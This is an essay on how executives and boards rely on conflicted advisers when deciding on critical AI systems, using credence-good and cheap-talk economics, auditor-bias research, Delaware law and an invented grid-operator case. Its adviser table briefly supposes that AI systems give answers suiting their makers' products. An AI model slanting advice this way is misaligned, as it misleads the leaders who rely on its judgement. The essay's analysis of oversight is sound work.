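# How executives decide on critical AI systems through advisers, and how conflicts of interest distort the advice

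## Why leaders depend on others to judge AI systems

People who run AI laboratories, hospitals and companies decide whether to release, buy or switch on AI systems that they have not examined themselves. They rely on advice from staff, consultants, vendors, outside testers and, increasingly, other AI systems. Many of these advisers stand to gain or lose from the decision. Economists have studied the general problem since the 1970s, mostly using doctors and car mechanics as examples, and philosophers have asked when a layperson can reasonably believe an expert. Research on the problem in AI is more recent and less extensive, and much of it comes from firms that sell advice on AI.

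A critical AI system is one whose failure or misuse could seriously harm people, essential services or the organisation. A simple statistical model that ranks hospital patients by risk can therefore be critical even when a far more capable system that drafts advertisements is not.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. When it decides whether to release a finished model, its chief executive needs to know whether a stranger could use the model to break into computer networks, and whether the safeguards would prevent this. To answer these questions, the executive depends on test results that specialists produced and that other specialists may interpret differently.

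A hospital director may have to decide whether to use a tool that predicts which patients will soon deteriorate. The tool may do badly on the hospital's wards even if it did well on the vendor's records. Nobody would notice at once, because a patient the tool misses looks like any other unflagged patient.

A company's management might consider letting AI agents act in its operations. An agent carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools, often without a person approving each step, so a wrong judgement can take effect before anyone has read it.

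In each case, one person or a small group signs off on the decision, while other people have the evidence. An adviser is any person, firm or AI system whose judgement a leader relies on instead of examining the matter personally. An adviser has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose from the leader's decision, whether or not this distorts its advice.

### The hours available

The most detailed record of how chief executives spend their time, Porter and Nohria's *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), predates today's AI systems. It tracked 27 heads of large companies around the clock for 13 weeks each. The executives' assistants coded the time in 15-minute blocks, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How CEOs manage time*. The companies had average annual revenue of $13.1 billion, and all 27 executives had attended a workshop for new chief executives at Harvard, where Porter and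 Nohria both worked.

The chief executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average, Fortune (2018) reported. They spent 72% of that time in about 37 meetings a week, and most chances to be alone lasted an hour or less, according to Associations Now (2018). That left about 17 hours a week for everything else, mostly in short stretches. BloombergQuint reported that they spent 55% of their meeting time with senior managers of their own companies and 1% with suppliers. A chief executive with such a calendar hears about a vendor's product mainly from subordinates.

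Twenty-seven people from one university's workshop are a narrow sample, and the head of an AI laboratory may well divide the week differently. Still, it seems unlikely that any of them could find several uninterrupted days to go through a single model's test results.

Directors, who sit on the board and supervise the executives, have far less time. Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, reports that independent directors' yearly commitment rose over a decade from under 250 hours to over 300. These figures come from a survey by his employer, the National Association of Corporate Directors. Spencer Stuart (2024), a firm that recruits directors, found in its own survey an average of 242 hours for public companies and 148 for private ones. In another edition, the firm reported 321 and 150, from a follow-up that only 95 directors answered.

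Self-reported hours evidently vary a lot. Even the highest figure is only about six hours a week for all business, including travel. Sikora doubts it can rise much further, because a director who works too many hours invites questions about their independence from management.

Boards are recruiting people who already understand the technology, but slowly. Sikora found that in the Russell 3000, an index of American listed companies, the share of directors whose biographies mention technology skills had risen by only a few percentage points in recent years, while the average board stayed at about ten members.

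### What boards know, and who decides

Consulting firms produced most of the available figures on boards' knowledge of AI, using surveys they paid for themselves. These firms often hope to sell something to the boards they report as lacking that knowledge, though this does not make the figures false.

Deloitte surveyed 695 directors and executives in 56 countries in January and February 2025 for its *Governance of AI* report. Of these, 66% said that their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI, down from 79% in the middle of 2024. Deloitte sells AI advice, so it benefits from a finding that boards need help, and this may have raised the figure. But people seldom rate their own boards too harshly, which would lower it. Nobody tested the directors' knowledge, so we can't tell which bias was stronger.

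Directors' knowledge of AI has probably improved since then. In a 2026 Deloitte survey reported by CIO Dive, 77% of respondents said that their directors had received briefings or education on AI in the past six months, and only 10% said that the board had taken no steps to become more competent. But a briefing can teach directors only a limited amount, and its value depends on who gives it.

Directors depend mostly on management to understand AI. In Deloitte's survey, 72% of respondents said the board talks about AI mainly with the chief information or technology officer, and 12% named the chief risk officer. Protiviti, another consulting firm, and BoardProspects, a board recruitment company, surveyed 772 directors and executives in late 2025 for *The Board's AI Moment* (2026). Among directors, 46% said they learn about AI from regular management briefings and 34% from guest speakers and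 outside advisers. In 19% of organisations, the board discusses AI only when management brings it up. So directors who educate themselves about AI, as recommended, often do so with help from the people whose projects the board is supposed to judge.

Protiviti's survey also shows how an adviser's evidence can favour a conclusion even when the numbers are accurate. AI is on the agenda of every board meeting in 63% of the organisations that report high returns from it, and in 13% of those that report low returns. Protiviti recommends that boards make AI a standing item. But the respondents rated their own returns, and the figures would fit equally well if success with AI led boards to discuss it more often.

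It is also often unclear who should receive the advice. Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, describes a Pearl Meyer survey that asked 116 directors, chief executives, other top executives and senior managers in May and June 2026 who makes the decisions about AI. Only 34% of top executives, the people nearest to the decision, said that this was consistently clear, compared with 53% of directors and 57% of managers below the top level.

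The 116 respondents were spread over several groups, so each percentage may rest on a few dozen answers, and the exact gaps deserve little weight. Pearl Meyer concluded that companies need clearer ownership of AI, a matter close to its own business. NACD's *Public Company Director Pay Rises 3% as Board Expectations Expand* (2026) describes the firm as a compensation and leadership consultancy.

In Protiviti's survey, 63% of respondents named the chief executive as accountable for the success of AI projects, 41% the chief information or technology officer, 35% the operations chief and 33% the finance chief. Respondents could choose more than one executive, and they named at least 1.7 on average. When several people share responsibility for a decision, each can assume that one of the others has looked at the evidence.

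### Why reading more does not close the gap

Leaders could be advised to study AI systems themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig examines this kind of advice in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He starts from the idea that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim. The layperson's reasons support the belief that the expert has made the necessary inquiry, but they add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself.

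A technology chief might report to the chief executive that an agent system is safe to connect. The chief executive has not run the tests, and probably could not run them or judge how well someone else had. The chief executive might not even follow why a given result supports the conclusion. Hardwig lists these four shortfalls and holds that belief can be rational despite all of them. He thinks a person who insisted on independent judgement in every matter would be worse off, ending up with crude and untested beliefs.

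He also sees limits to how well a layperson can pick experts. Asking good questions will expose a few incompetents, "but only the more obvious ones", because confirming a suspicion about one's doctor generally takes a doctor's knowledge. It is sensible to ask other experts about the first, but the layperson then depends on their judgment too.

Hardwig even says that a patient should not read up on an illness and then make his own diagnosis. It seems right that executives should not judge AI systems on their own either, but telling them not to read about the systems seems too strict. An executive who knows what it means to test a system on unfamiliar data can at least ask whether anyone has done it.

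Conflicts of interest are a larger problem for applying his argument to executives and their advisers. He argues that B should defer to A when B has good reasons to trust A's inquiry. If A earns a bonus when B agrees, A's evidence may be as good as before, but B has less reason to rely on A's account of it.

Even leaders with the skill to evaluate an AI system cannot see some of the evidence. Vendors keep training data and test results confidential, and developers do not publish everything they know about their models' weaknesses. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on early warning systems that public institutions obtain from vendors, notes that technical complexity and restricted access often make real oversight infeasible, even where a contract grants audit rights. Many public agencies that lack technical staff see buying from a vendor as their only option, but without such staff they are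 the least able to inspect the systems they depend on. The paper also describes AI features that enter existing products through subscriptions, cheap purchases or donations without any review, in which case the leader never learns that there was a decision to make.

Developers also release new models within months of the last ones. An executive who spent the spring learning to interpret one model's test results might find in the autumn that the vendor had switched the product to another model, with different strengths and different ways of failing. The executive's general understanding would still be useful, but the decision requires knowledge of the particular system, which would be out of date.

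### Advice as a credence good

Economists call services of this kind credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts credence goods with ordinary goods such as petrol, whose quality buyers already know; clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying; and wine, which buyers can judge once they drink it.

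Karni later restated the two conditions in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020): the customer lacks the expertise to assess what service is needed, and it is cheaper for one seller to provide both the diagnosis and the service. The seller therefore tells the customer what to buy.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sorts what can go wrong into three kinds. In undertreatment, the customer needs a thorough job but gets a cheap one. In overtreatment, the customer needs only a cheap job but gets an expensive one, which works equally well, so the customer never notices the difference. In overcharging, the seller does the cheap job and bills for the expensive one.

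All three have counterparts in advice on AI. A hospital may get a quick review of a prediction tool that needed a full trial on its own patients. A company may install many AI agents when a scheduling program would have been enough. A consultancy may bill for thorough testing when its staff tested the system only superficially.

Which of these a seller commits depends on what the customer can check. Suppose that the customer pays only if the car runs afterwards and cannot see what the mechanic did. The mechanic then makes the small repair and charges for the big one. If the customer asks to see the replaced parts, the mechanic has to do the work he bills for, and the temptation moves to unnecessary work. Write p and c for the price and the cost of each job. The mechanic gains by recommending the big repair to someone who needs the small one whenever

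p(big) − c(big) > p(small) − c(small).

An adviser has no financial reason to mislead if it earns the same margin whichever recommendation it makes. But a consultancy that would install the system usually earns only its advisory fee if it recommends against it, while a recommendation to go ahead also brings the larger installation job.

Markets can sometimes prevent dishonest advice by themselves. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competing sellers will choose prices that keep them honest if three conditions hold: customers are alike, splitting diagnosis from repair would cost so much that customers stay with the seller who diagnosed them, and either the customer can verify the work or the law makes the seller answer for inadequate work. Chiu and Karni find that no equilibrium is free of fraud when customers differ in how hard it is for them to get a second opinion and in how patient they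 are. Advice on critical AI systems seems unlikely to meet the third condition, because a leader can rarely verify the analysis behind a recommendation, and it is difficult to hold an adviser liable for a failure that has many possible causes.

The best-known evidence that the buyer's knowledge matters comes from surgery. Chiu and Karni cite a finding from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had one third more operations than doctors and their relatives. This is what one would expect if surgeons recommended fewer operations to people who could tell whether they needed them, although doctors may also be healthier or like surgery less.

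Advice on AI is harder to judge by its results than a car repair, because the car's owner at least knows whether the car now runs. Serious failures of a critical AI system may be so rare that even bad advice would usually be followed by a year without an accident. A leader who turns a system down on somebody's advice may never find out what it would have done.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) instead treats AI systems more like used cars, whose quality buyers discover only through use. That is reasonable for a writing assistant, since its owner can learn most of what they need to know in a week. But even in that model, one kind of poor system has the same measured accuracy as a good one and performs worse only on data unlike its training data. In a hospital, it might take years of records to detect that flaw. Much of a critical system's everyday convenience is therefore an experience good,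 while its safety is closer to a credence good, and a leader who judges its safety by its convenience will tend to be too confident.

### The advisers and how they earn

Advisers differ in what they know, and also in which answer pays them.

| Adviser | Source of income | Answer that tends to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Salary, bonus, budget, standing in the organisation | "Yes" for the head of the project; often "no" for the officer who would take the blame for an accident |
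| Consultants | Fees for advice, then fees for installation | "Yes", when installation work follows |
| Vendors | The price of the system | "Yes" |
| Outside evaluators (organisations separate from the developer that test a model or its safeguards) | Fees from the developer, grants or public money | An answer that keeps the developer willing to grant access, where the evaluator depends on it |
| AI systems | None of their own; the user pays the maker | An answer that suits the maker's products, if the maker has shaped the system that way |

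The list is simplified. For example, several large consultancies have partnerships with AI companies, and a vendor's engineer may privately hope that a careless customer goes elsewhere.

AI systems are the newest source of advice, and much of their use is hidden. Korn Ferry's *The CEO's Hidden Helper* (2026) describes chief executives who consult chatbots, often quietly, on decisions they used to discuss with their executives. George Westerman, an MIT lecturer who trains such executives, recalls one who faced big decisions about AI and told him, "I have no one to ask the stupid questions to." A large part of a chatbot's appeal may be that executives can ask it such questions without feeling stupid. Korn Ferry recommends more training, but its business is recruiting and developing executives.

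Boards have few rules for using AI in their own work. Deloitte surveyed directors of 92 public and 14 private companies about this. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's summary, *Deloitte Survey Tracks Corporate Boards' Use of AI* (2026), reports that 47% of respondents at public companies said their company did not expressly support AI in board work, and 51% said it had no AI policy specific to the board. Only 8% had company-approved tools for this work.

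### Conflict of interest, error and incompetence

Bad advice has several causes, and people who have just suffered from it are quick to suspect the worst one. Suppose an adviser recommends a prediction tool to a hospital, and the tool misses half the patients it should have flagged.

When a hospital installs an AI tool on an adviser's recommendation and the tool performs poorly, the bad advice may have come from error, incompetence or a conflict of interest. Even a competent and honest adviser will sometimes make an error, such as testing the tool carefully on last year's records before the hospital starts admitting a different mix of patients. An incompetent adviser may never have learned that a tool needs testing on the hospital's own records. An adviser with a conflict of interest may earn money from the installation and base the recommendation on the months when the tool did well. Patients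 are no better off when the cause is error or incompetence.

Advisers who make honest mistakes will sometimes recommend a bad system and sometimes reject a good one, but a conflict of interest repeatedly pushes an adviser towards the answer that pays. If the same answer pays several advisers, the conflict pushes them all the same way. A useful test is to imagine the payment reversed. If the adviser would then have given different advice on the same evidence, the interest influenced the original advice. Incompetence alone would have made the advice just as bad either way.

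Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave differences in ability, and effort that the customer cannot observe, out of their analysis because these are less specific to credence goods, not because they matter less. In practice, a conflict of interest can also affect effort. An adviser who hopes for a "yes" may tell no lies but stop looking once the evidence seems good enough. This looks like carelessness, and the adviser may sincerely believe that it was only carelessness.

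An adviser can have a conflict of interest even when all of the advice is true, because the conflict comes from the adviser's situation. How much it matters depends on the adviser's bias, which is the distance between the decision the adviser wants and the one that is best for the leader. Economic models of biased advice start from that distance. For example, a vendor whose product is the best choice for the leader has a large stake in the decision but no bias in that case.

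### An invented case: the network operator

The company in this example is invented, as are all its figures. It operates an electricity network and may buy an AI agent system to plan switching and maintenance. Switching means opening and closing circuits to route power around a fault or to make a line safe before a crew works on it. The system is critical by the definition above, because a bad plan could black out a district or leave a line live while people are repairing it.

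The vendor asks 12 million dollars a year for three years, or 36 million in all. The chief executive has ten hours to spend on the decision, less than a sixth of the working week that Porter and Nohria measured. The company's technology chief favours the purchase and has a bonus that depends on the rollout. A consultancy is advising on the decision for a fee of 400,000 dollars, which it keeps whatever the company decides. If the company buys the system, the consultancy also expects 9 million dollars of installation work, more than twenty times the fee.

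The vendor, the technology chief and the consultancy all do better if the chief executive agrees. This doesn't show that the system is poor or that anyone is dishonest, and the technology chief may have pressed for the bonus because the system is good. But they will recommend the system if it is sound, and if they follow their interests they will also recommend it if it is unsound, so the chief executive cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether the system is sound.

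## What to decide oneself and what to hand to an interested adviser

The chief executive of the hypothetical network operator has ten hours and three advisers who all gain from a purchase. The chief executive could ignore them, listen and then decide, or let one of them decide, with or without limits. Economists have worked out when each option is best, but their assumptions fit some parts of a decision on a critical AI system well and other parts badly.

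### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to make a decision formal authority, and effective control over it real authority. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike. With some effort, either may learn what the projects would bring. If the superior learns this, she picks the project that suits her best. Otherwise, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior keeps formal authority.

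Write E for the probability that the superior learns what the projects are worth, and e for the probability that the subordinate does. B is the value to the superior of her favourite project, and α is the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she can expect to gain

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

If a busy superior has E = 0.1 and her well-informed subordinate has e = 0.9, the superior's choice takes effect 10% of the time and the subordinate's 81% of the time. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough, and nothing happens. If α is 0.6, the superior gets, on average, about 59% of what a perfectly informed superior would get.

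The chief executive could do more research herself, but that takes time, and a subordinate who expects her to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. Aghion and Tirole therefore find that handing over formal authority makes the subordinate work harder, but the superior gives up control. A technology chief who knows that the chief executive will redo every comparison probably won't make a very careful one.

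In this model, it is sensible for the superior to approve blindly only because the subordinate's favourite project never harms her. Aghion and Tirole drop this assumption in a footnote, where one of the serious projects would cause her a loss. She should then approve the subordinate's choice only after receiving verifiable information that rules out the harmful project. For a critical AI system, the footnote is a better guide than the main model. A chief executive who cannot rank the options can still refuse to sign until someone has ruled out the dangerous one with evidence that others can check.

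### How much an interested adviser can say

Much advice cannot be verified. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker with different interests. Economists call such communication cheap talk when speaking costs nothing and the listener cannot check what the speaker says. Lecture notes from Columbia University explain the result with the usual teaching example, in which each party's loss is the squared distance between the decision and the one that party prefers, and every possible truth is equally likely.

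Suppose the network operator's leader has to choose what share of the operator's switching the AI system should plan, from 0 to 1. The adviser knows the right share, while the leader knows only that every share is equally likely to be right. The leader's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen share and the right one. The adviser prefers a share that is higher than the right one by b, the adviser's bias, so the adviser's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen share and this preferred share. Both sides know b.

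Exact reports cannot work here. If the leader believed them, the adviser would add b to the true number. A leader who expected this would subtract b, the adviser would then add more, and soon the leader could learn nothing from the numbers. Crawford and Sobel showed that vague reports can work. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing only its own behavior, the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in part of the proof, and the theorem stands.

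Take two messages, with "low" for any right share below x and "high" for any above it. A leader who hears "low" chooses the middle of the lower interval, x/2, and one who hears "high" chooses (1 + x)/2. An adviser who sees that the right share is exactly x must not care which message to send. Otherwise advisers who saw something slightly different from x would switch messages. This adviser wants x + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the leader's two possible choices:

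x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, so x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the split comes at 0.3. The leader chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An adviser who sees 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices. The message that goes against the adviser's interest, "low", is also the more precise one, since it covers less than a third of the range.

If the truth lies in an interval of width w and the leader picks the midpoint, the expected squared error is w²/12. The truth falls in that interval with probability w, so the leader's expected loss across the two intervals is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without advice it would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so one word from a mildly biased adviser reduces the expected loss by more than 60%.

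By the same reasoning, each interval must be wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 here, and three such intervals do not fit between 0 and 1. Unverifiable advice from this adviser can therefore credibly convey no more than "low" or "high", however long the report. Even that much is not certain, because there is always another equilibrium in which the leader ignores whatever the adviser says.

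Two messages can be informative only if the split between them is above 0, which requires a bias b below 0.25. An adviser with b = 0.3 would say "high" whatever the truth was, so the leader would learn nothing and again expect to lose 0.083.

### Letting the adviser decide

The leader could instead let the adviser decide. The adviser would choose a share that is too high by b every time, which gives a loss of b². With b = 0.1 the loss is 0.010, about a third of the loss from listening to the adviser and then deciding. With b = 0.3 it is 0.090, slightly more than the loss from deciding without advice.

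*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) established the general result that a leader does better by delegating to a better-informed person than by listening to their advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the leader's own uncertainty. In the example, two-message advice gives a loss of b² + 1/48, so it is always worse than delegation. The leader who listens keeps control but has to act on a vague message, and loses more from the vagueness than they would from the other person's bias if they delegated.

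Delegation also works better with an upper limit. Suppose the leader lets the adviser choose any share up to 1 − b. The adviser still overshoots by b for most truths. When the limit stops the adviser, the share chosen is too low for some truths and too high for others, but right on average. The expected loss falls to b² − 4b³/3.

| Leader's expected loss | Adviser wants 0.1 more | Adviser wants 0.3 more |
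|---|---|---|
| Decide without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Listen, then decide | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Hand over the decision | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Hand it over with an upper limit | 0.009 | 0.054 |

The adviser with b = 0.3 cannot tell the leader anything credible, but becomes useful once the leader sets a limit of 0.7. Setting a limit beforehand is different from keeping a veto, which lets the leader reject the adviser's choice afterwards. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the leader worse off unless the conflict is extreme. One plausible reason is that an adviser who fears rejection adjusts the proposal to what the leader will accept, so some of the adviser's information is lost again.

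Executives often face a yes-or-no question instead of a scale, which changes how taking advice compares with delegating. *Accept or Reject* models an adviser who has an interest in approval and recommends a project of uncertain quality. The adviser recommends some bad projects, but enough good ones that approval is worthwhile on average. If the leader has no information of their own, listening to this adviser leads to the same outcome as delegating, and a more biased adviser gets more bad projects through. A chief executive who asks only "Should we buy it?" and knows nothing else has therefore in effect delegated the decision, even though they still sign the contract. Asking how much to buy, where to use it and within what limits leaves more for the chief executive to decide.

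### Where critical systems differ

A squared loss function penalises errors of the same size equally, whether they are too high or too low, which is reasonable for an office thermostat. On an electricity network, relying too much on a faulty AI system could kill someone, while leaving too much work to the planners adds to the wage bill.

Suppose, in the example, that too large a share is k times as bad as one that is too small by the same amount. An adviser with b = 0.1 who makes the decision always overshoots, at a loss of 0.01k. A leader without advice can play safe with a low share, ideally 1/(1 + √k), for an expected loss of k/(3(1 + √k)²). Once k passes about 23, deciding without advice is better than full delegation, even though the same mild bias was harmless when losses were symmetric. At k = 100, the uninformed leader gives the system 9% of the switching and has an expected loss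 of 0.28, compared with 1.00 under delegation.

The model also assumes that the leader knows the bias. The network operator's chief executive knows about the technology chief's bonus but may not know that the technology chief hopes for a job with the vendor. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average loss from delegation is 0.08. That is twice the loss with a known bias of 0.2 and almost as large as the loss with no adviser.

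Advisers on AI are often unsure. A vendor may know its product well but not the customer's network, and nobody may know how an agent system behaves during a storm that knocks out several lines at once. If an honest, unbiased adviser's estimates typically miss by 0.3 and the adviser makes no allowance for this, a leader who trusts the advice has a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.083 if the leader ignores it.

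An adviser may find it convenient not to know some things. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition (2018)* models an adviser who has to pay for information and can always buy a coarser version for less. Such an adviser tells the leader everything they learn, because they would not pay for a finding they planned to hide. An adviser who avoided an awkward test can truthfully say that they have held nothing back, so it is better to ask which tests they considered and decided against.

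### Advisers who believe their own advice

Crawford and Sobel's adviser knows the truth and deliberately distorts it. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) write about financial auditors, who check a company's accounts for investors although the company's managers can hire and fire them. They interpret the psychological research as showing that deliberate corruption is probably the exception among professionals and unconscious bias is far more common.

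People with a stake in a conclusion focus on the evidence for it. When they cannot ignore contrary evidence, they examine it more critically than supporting evidence. Opposing sides do this even when they have the same information. Moore and colleagues cite research that found these biases in professionals as well as laypeople, which suggests that training does not remove them.

"Moral seduction" is a term for the way small pressures add up. For example, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year, the client goes a little further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are working together to hide what they did before. This is a hypothesis about how firms such as Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, came to approve accounts that they should have rejected. An adviser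 on AI systems who accepted a weak test for a pilot project might similarly find it awkward to demand a proper one before the full rollout.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party affected both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective in private. This suggests that they believed their slanted assessments.

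Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some studies found that high consulting fees biased auditors, while others disputed this. Their critic Nelson wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Advisers on AI probably deceive themselves as auditors do, but none of this research measures by how much.

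A leader who knew the size of a sincere adviser's bias could easily correct for it, but nobody knows it, including the adviser. Asking for an honest opinion does not help, because a sincere adviser has already given one.

Moore and colleagues also cite two findings that a leader can use. The first is that people are more cautious about indulging their own preferences when they make a proposal than when they only approve someone else's. A chief executive who would also profit from a rollout should therefore write down the limits before seeing the technology chief's plan. The second is that people reason more self-critically when they answer to someone whose views they cannot guess. A chief executive who wants careful advice should therefore avoid showing enthusiasm for the system while the advisers are still working.

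### What to keep and what to hand over

The leader should personally decide four questions: what the system is for, how much harm is acceptable, who would bear it, and whether the company can reverse the decision. Advisers can handle questions about test results, security and cost.

An adviser who defines a project's purpose can settle the rest of the decision. Every way to "introduce AI agents in grid operations" includes buying some, but a grid operator that wants to shorten power cuts might instead hire more staff or use an ordinary scheduling program.

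Experts may know how often a system fails, but they have no special knowledge of what failure rate is acceptable. An adviser who profits if the system is approved will tend to accept whatever rate it achieves. The leader therefore has to set the limit before the results arrive.

Advisers are rarely the people who would suffer from a failure. Aghion and Tirole note that companies usually keep central control over decisions that greatly affect other divisions or the company's future, because the option a division manager prefers may be bad for everyone else. Crews and customers are like those other divisions, since the option an adviser prefers may be bad for them and no adviser's bonus depends on their safety.

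The easier a decision is to reverse, the more safely a leader can delegate it. Aghion and Tirole describe what they call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate can start a project without permission and the superior can stop it later. Because stopping it also does harm, she steps in only when letting it continue would do more. This suits a maintenance schedule, which the company can replace the following week, but is useless once a switching instruction has put a crew in contact with a live line.

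Questions about test results, security and cost are better suited to interested advisers because other people can check much of what the advisers report. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable information, in which a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. When evidence is verifiable, a leader can ask for whatever is missing. For example, a log of every plan the system produced in a test is verifiable, while the statement "our engineers are comfortable with it" is cheap talk.

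Security can be only partly checked. A tester who has broken into the system can show how, and then it hardly matters who paid for the test. Nobody can show in the same way that a break-in is impossible. When a tester reports finding nothing, the value of the report depends on how hard the tester tried, so the tester's interests matter much more.

Facts and values can't be fully separated either. Testing a system requires deciding what counts as a failure, and a tester who counts only blackouts has already decided that near misses are acceptable. The leader doesn't need to design the test but should approve the list of what counts as a failure.

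### Ten hours at the network operator

Before reading any proposal, the chief executive spends an hour considering the purpose, which is to restore power faster after faults. The chief executive asks what a conventional scheduling program would achieve, an option none of the three advisers had a reason to mention.

The executive spends two hours deciding what harm is acceptable, in a meeting with the head of the field crews and a senior control-room engineer. They agree that no saving justifies a live line during repairs, so no crew will start work under a plan from the system until a person has confirmed that the line is dead. For blackouts, they accept as many customer hours of lost supply as the company's own planners caused in an average year.

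Finding out who would suffer from the failures takes another hour. One hospital sits at the end of a single line, and several hundred households depend on medical equipment at home, so the first stage excludes their districts.

The chief executive spends two hours on how to make the decision reversible, and asks the vendor for the right to leave the three-year contract after the first year for a fee of 2 million dollars. A failed trial would then cost 14 million in payments to the vendor instead of the full 36 million. The planners will continue to do part of the switching by hand, because if they forgot how, the company couldn't in practice leave the contract.

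The advisers work while the chief executive does other things. The consultancy runs the system on last year's recorded faults, without connecting it to the network, and hands over every plan, including those that would have broken a limit. The security staff try to feed the system false instructions. The finance department adds the installation work to the vendor's price and gets a total of 45 million dollars. The chief executive reads the answers in three hours and uses the last one to decide.

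The chief executive could approve the system with a limit, letting it draft maintenance schedules everywhere but plan switching in only two districts, and leave the technology chief to run the rollout within that limit. In the model, such a limit made even a strongly biased adviser useful.

The technology chief could also control how much monitoring to build. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found that sharing control over two connected activities can improve what the adviser tells the leader if the activities complement each other, but makes communication worse if one can replace the other. Monitoring probably complements switching, because it becomes more valuable as the system plans more switching.

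### What the law expects of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law governs their boards wherever they do business. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* gives a company's board formal authority to direct its affairs. Directors can't examine everything, and section 141(e) allows for this. Board and committee members "shall [...] be fully protected in relying in good faith" (quoted in Uebler, 2010) on the company's records and on reports from officers and outside experts. To rely on an outside expert, directors must reasonably believe that the expert is competent, and the company must have selected the expert with reasonable care (Skadden, 2014).

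The section names directors and committee members, not officers. A chief executive who also sits on the board can rely on it when acting as a director, but its wording does not cover decisions made as an officer. It does not cover a chief technology officer with no board seat at all. Delaware's courts still hold officers to the same basic duties of care and loyalty as directors. The person who chooses an AI system may therefore have less statutory protection than the directors who approve the choice after a short presentation.

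Directors seldom need Delaware's defense of reliance on experts, because other rules and insurance usually shield them from personal liability, according to *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The defense can matter when a transaction involves a conflict of interest or when directors were grossly negligent in gathering information. The article suggests that courts should consider how the directors chose the expert and whether they tried to understand the opinion. Under that test, a director who didn't read a technical report would have a weak case for relying on it.

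The leading case on an adviser's conflict of interest is *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2015). Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, hired the bank RBC to advise on its future. The parent company of its main competitor was also coming up for sale, and RBC hoped to earn fees by lending to the bidders. To improve its chances, RBC timed Rural/Metro's sale to coincide with the other sale, and did not tell the board why. The timing made it harder for some likely buyers to bid. Near the end, RBC also tried to win financing work from Warburg Pincus, which bought Rural/Metro.

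The board met at 11 p.m. to consider the offer, with the first valuation material it had received in about three months. It did not know that RBC had lowered parts of its analysis while seeking business from the buyer. The directors approved the sale after midnight. They had formal authority throughout, but RBC and the director who led the sale had most of the real authority.

The trial court put the shareholders' loss at 91.3 million dollars and held RBC liable for 75.8 million. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment and wrote that directors overseeing a sale must be active and reasonably informed, which includes "identifying and responding to actual or potential conflicts of interest". It did not require them to investigate their advisers continually. Since the adviser may be the only one who knows about a conflict, the board should insist on disclosure throughout the process. A board can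 consent to a conflict but then has to supervise that adviser more closely.

The case concerned the sale of a whole company, which Delaware courts review more strictly than ordinary business decisions. When a board buys an AI system, courts would normally apply the business judgment rule, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Directors are therefore unlikely to lose a lawsuit merely for trusting a conflicted consultancy about software. The case is still a good warning, because RBC used its control over the timing and the evidence to steer a decision that others formally made.

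A careless adviser would usually escape this kind of liability. In *Singh v. Attenborough*, a later Delaware case, the court explained that advisers have strong protection and that shareholders must show the adviser acted knowingly. An adviser who acts in bad faith can still be liable, as RBC was. But the self-deception that Moore and colleagues describe would be very hard to prove as bad faith, so a leader should not count on the courts to keep advisers careful.

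A different rule, Delaware's section 144 (revised in 2025), applies when a director or officer has a personal stake in a transaction, for example by owning shares in the AI vendor. Richards, Layton & Finger (2025), a Delaware law firm, advises directors who approve such transactions to review all the material information and, where appropriate, to consult competent outside experts chosen in good faith and with reasonable care.

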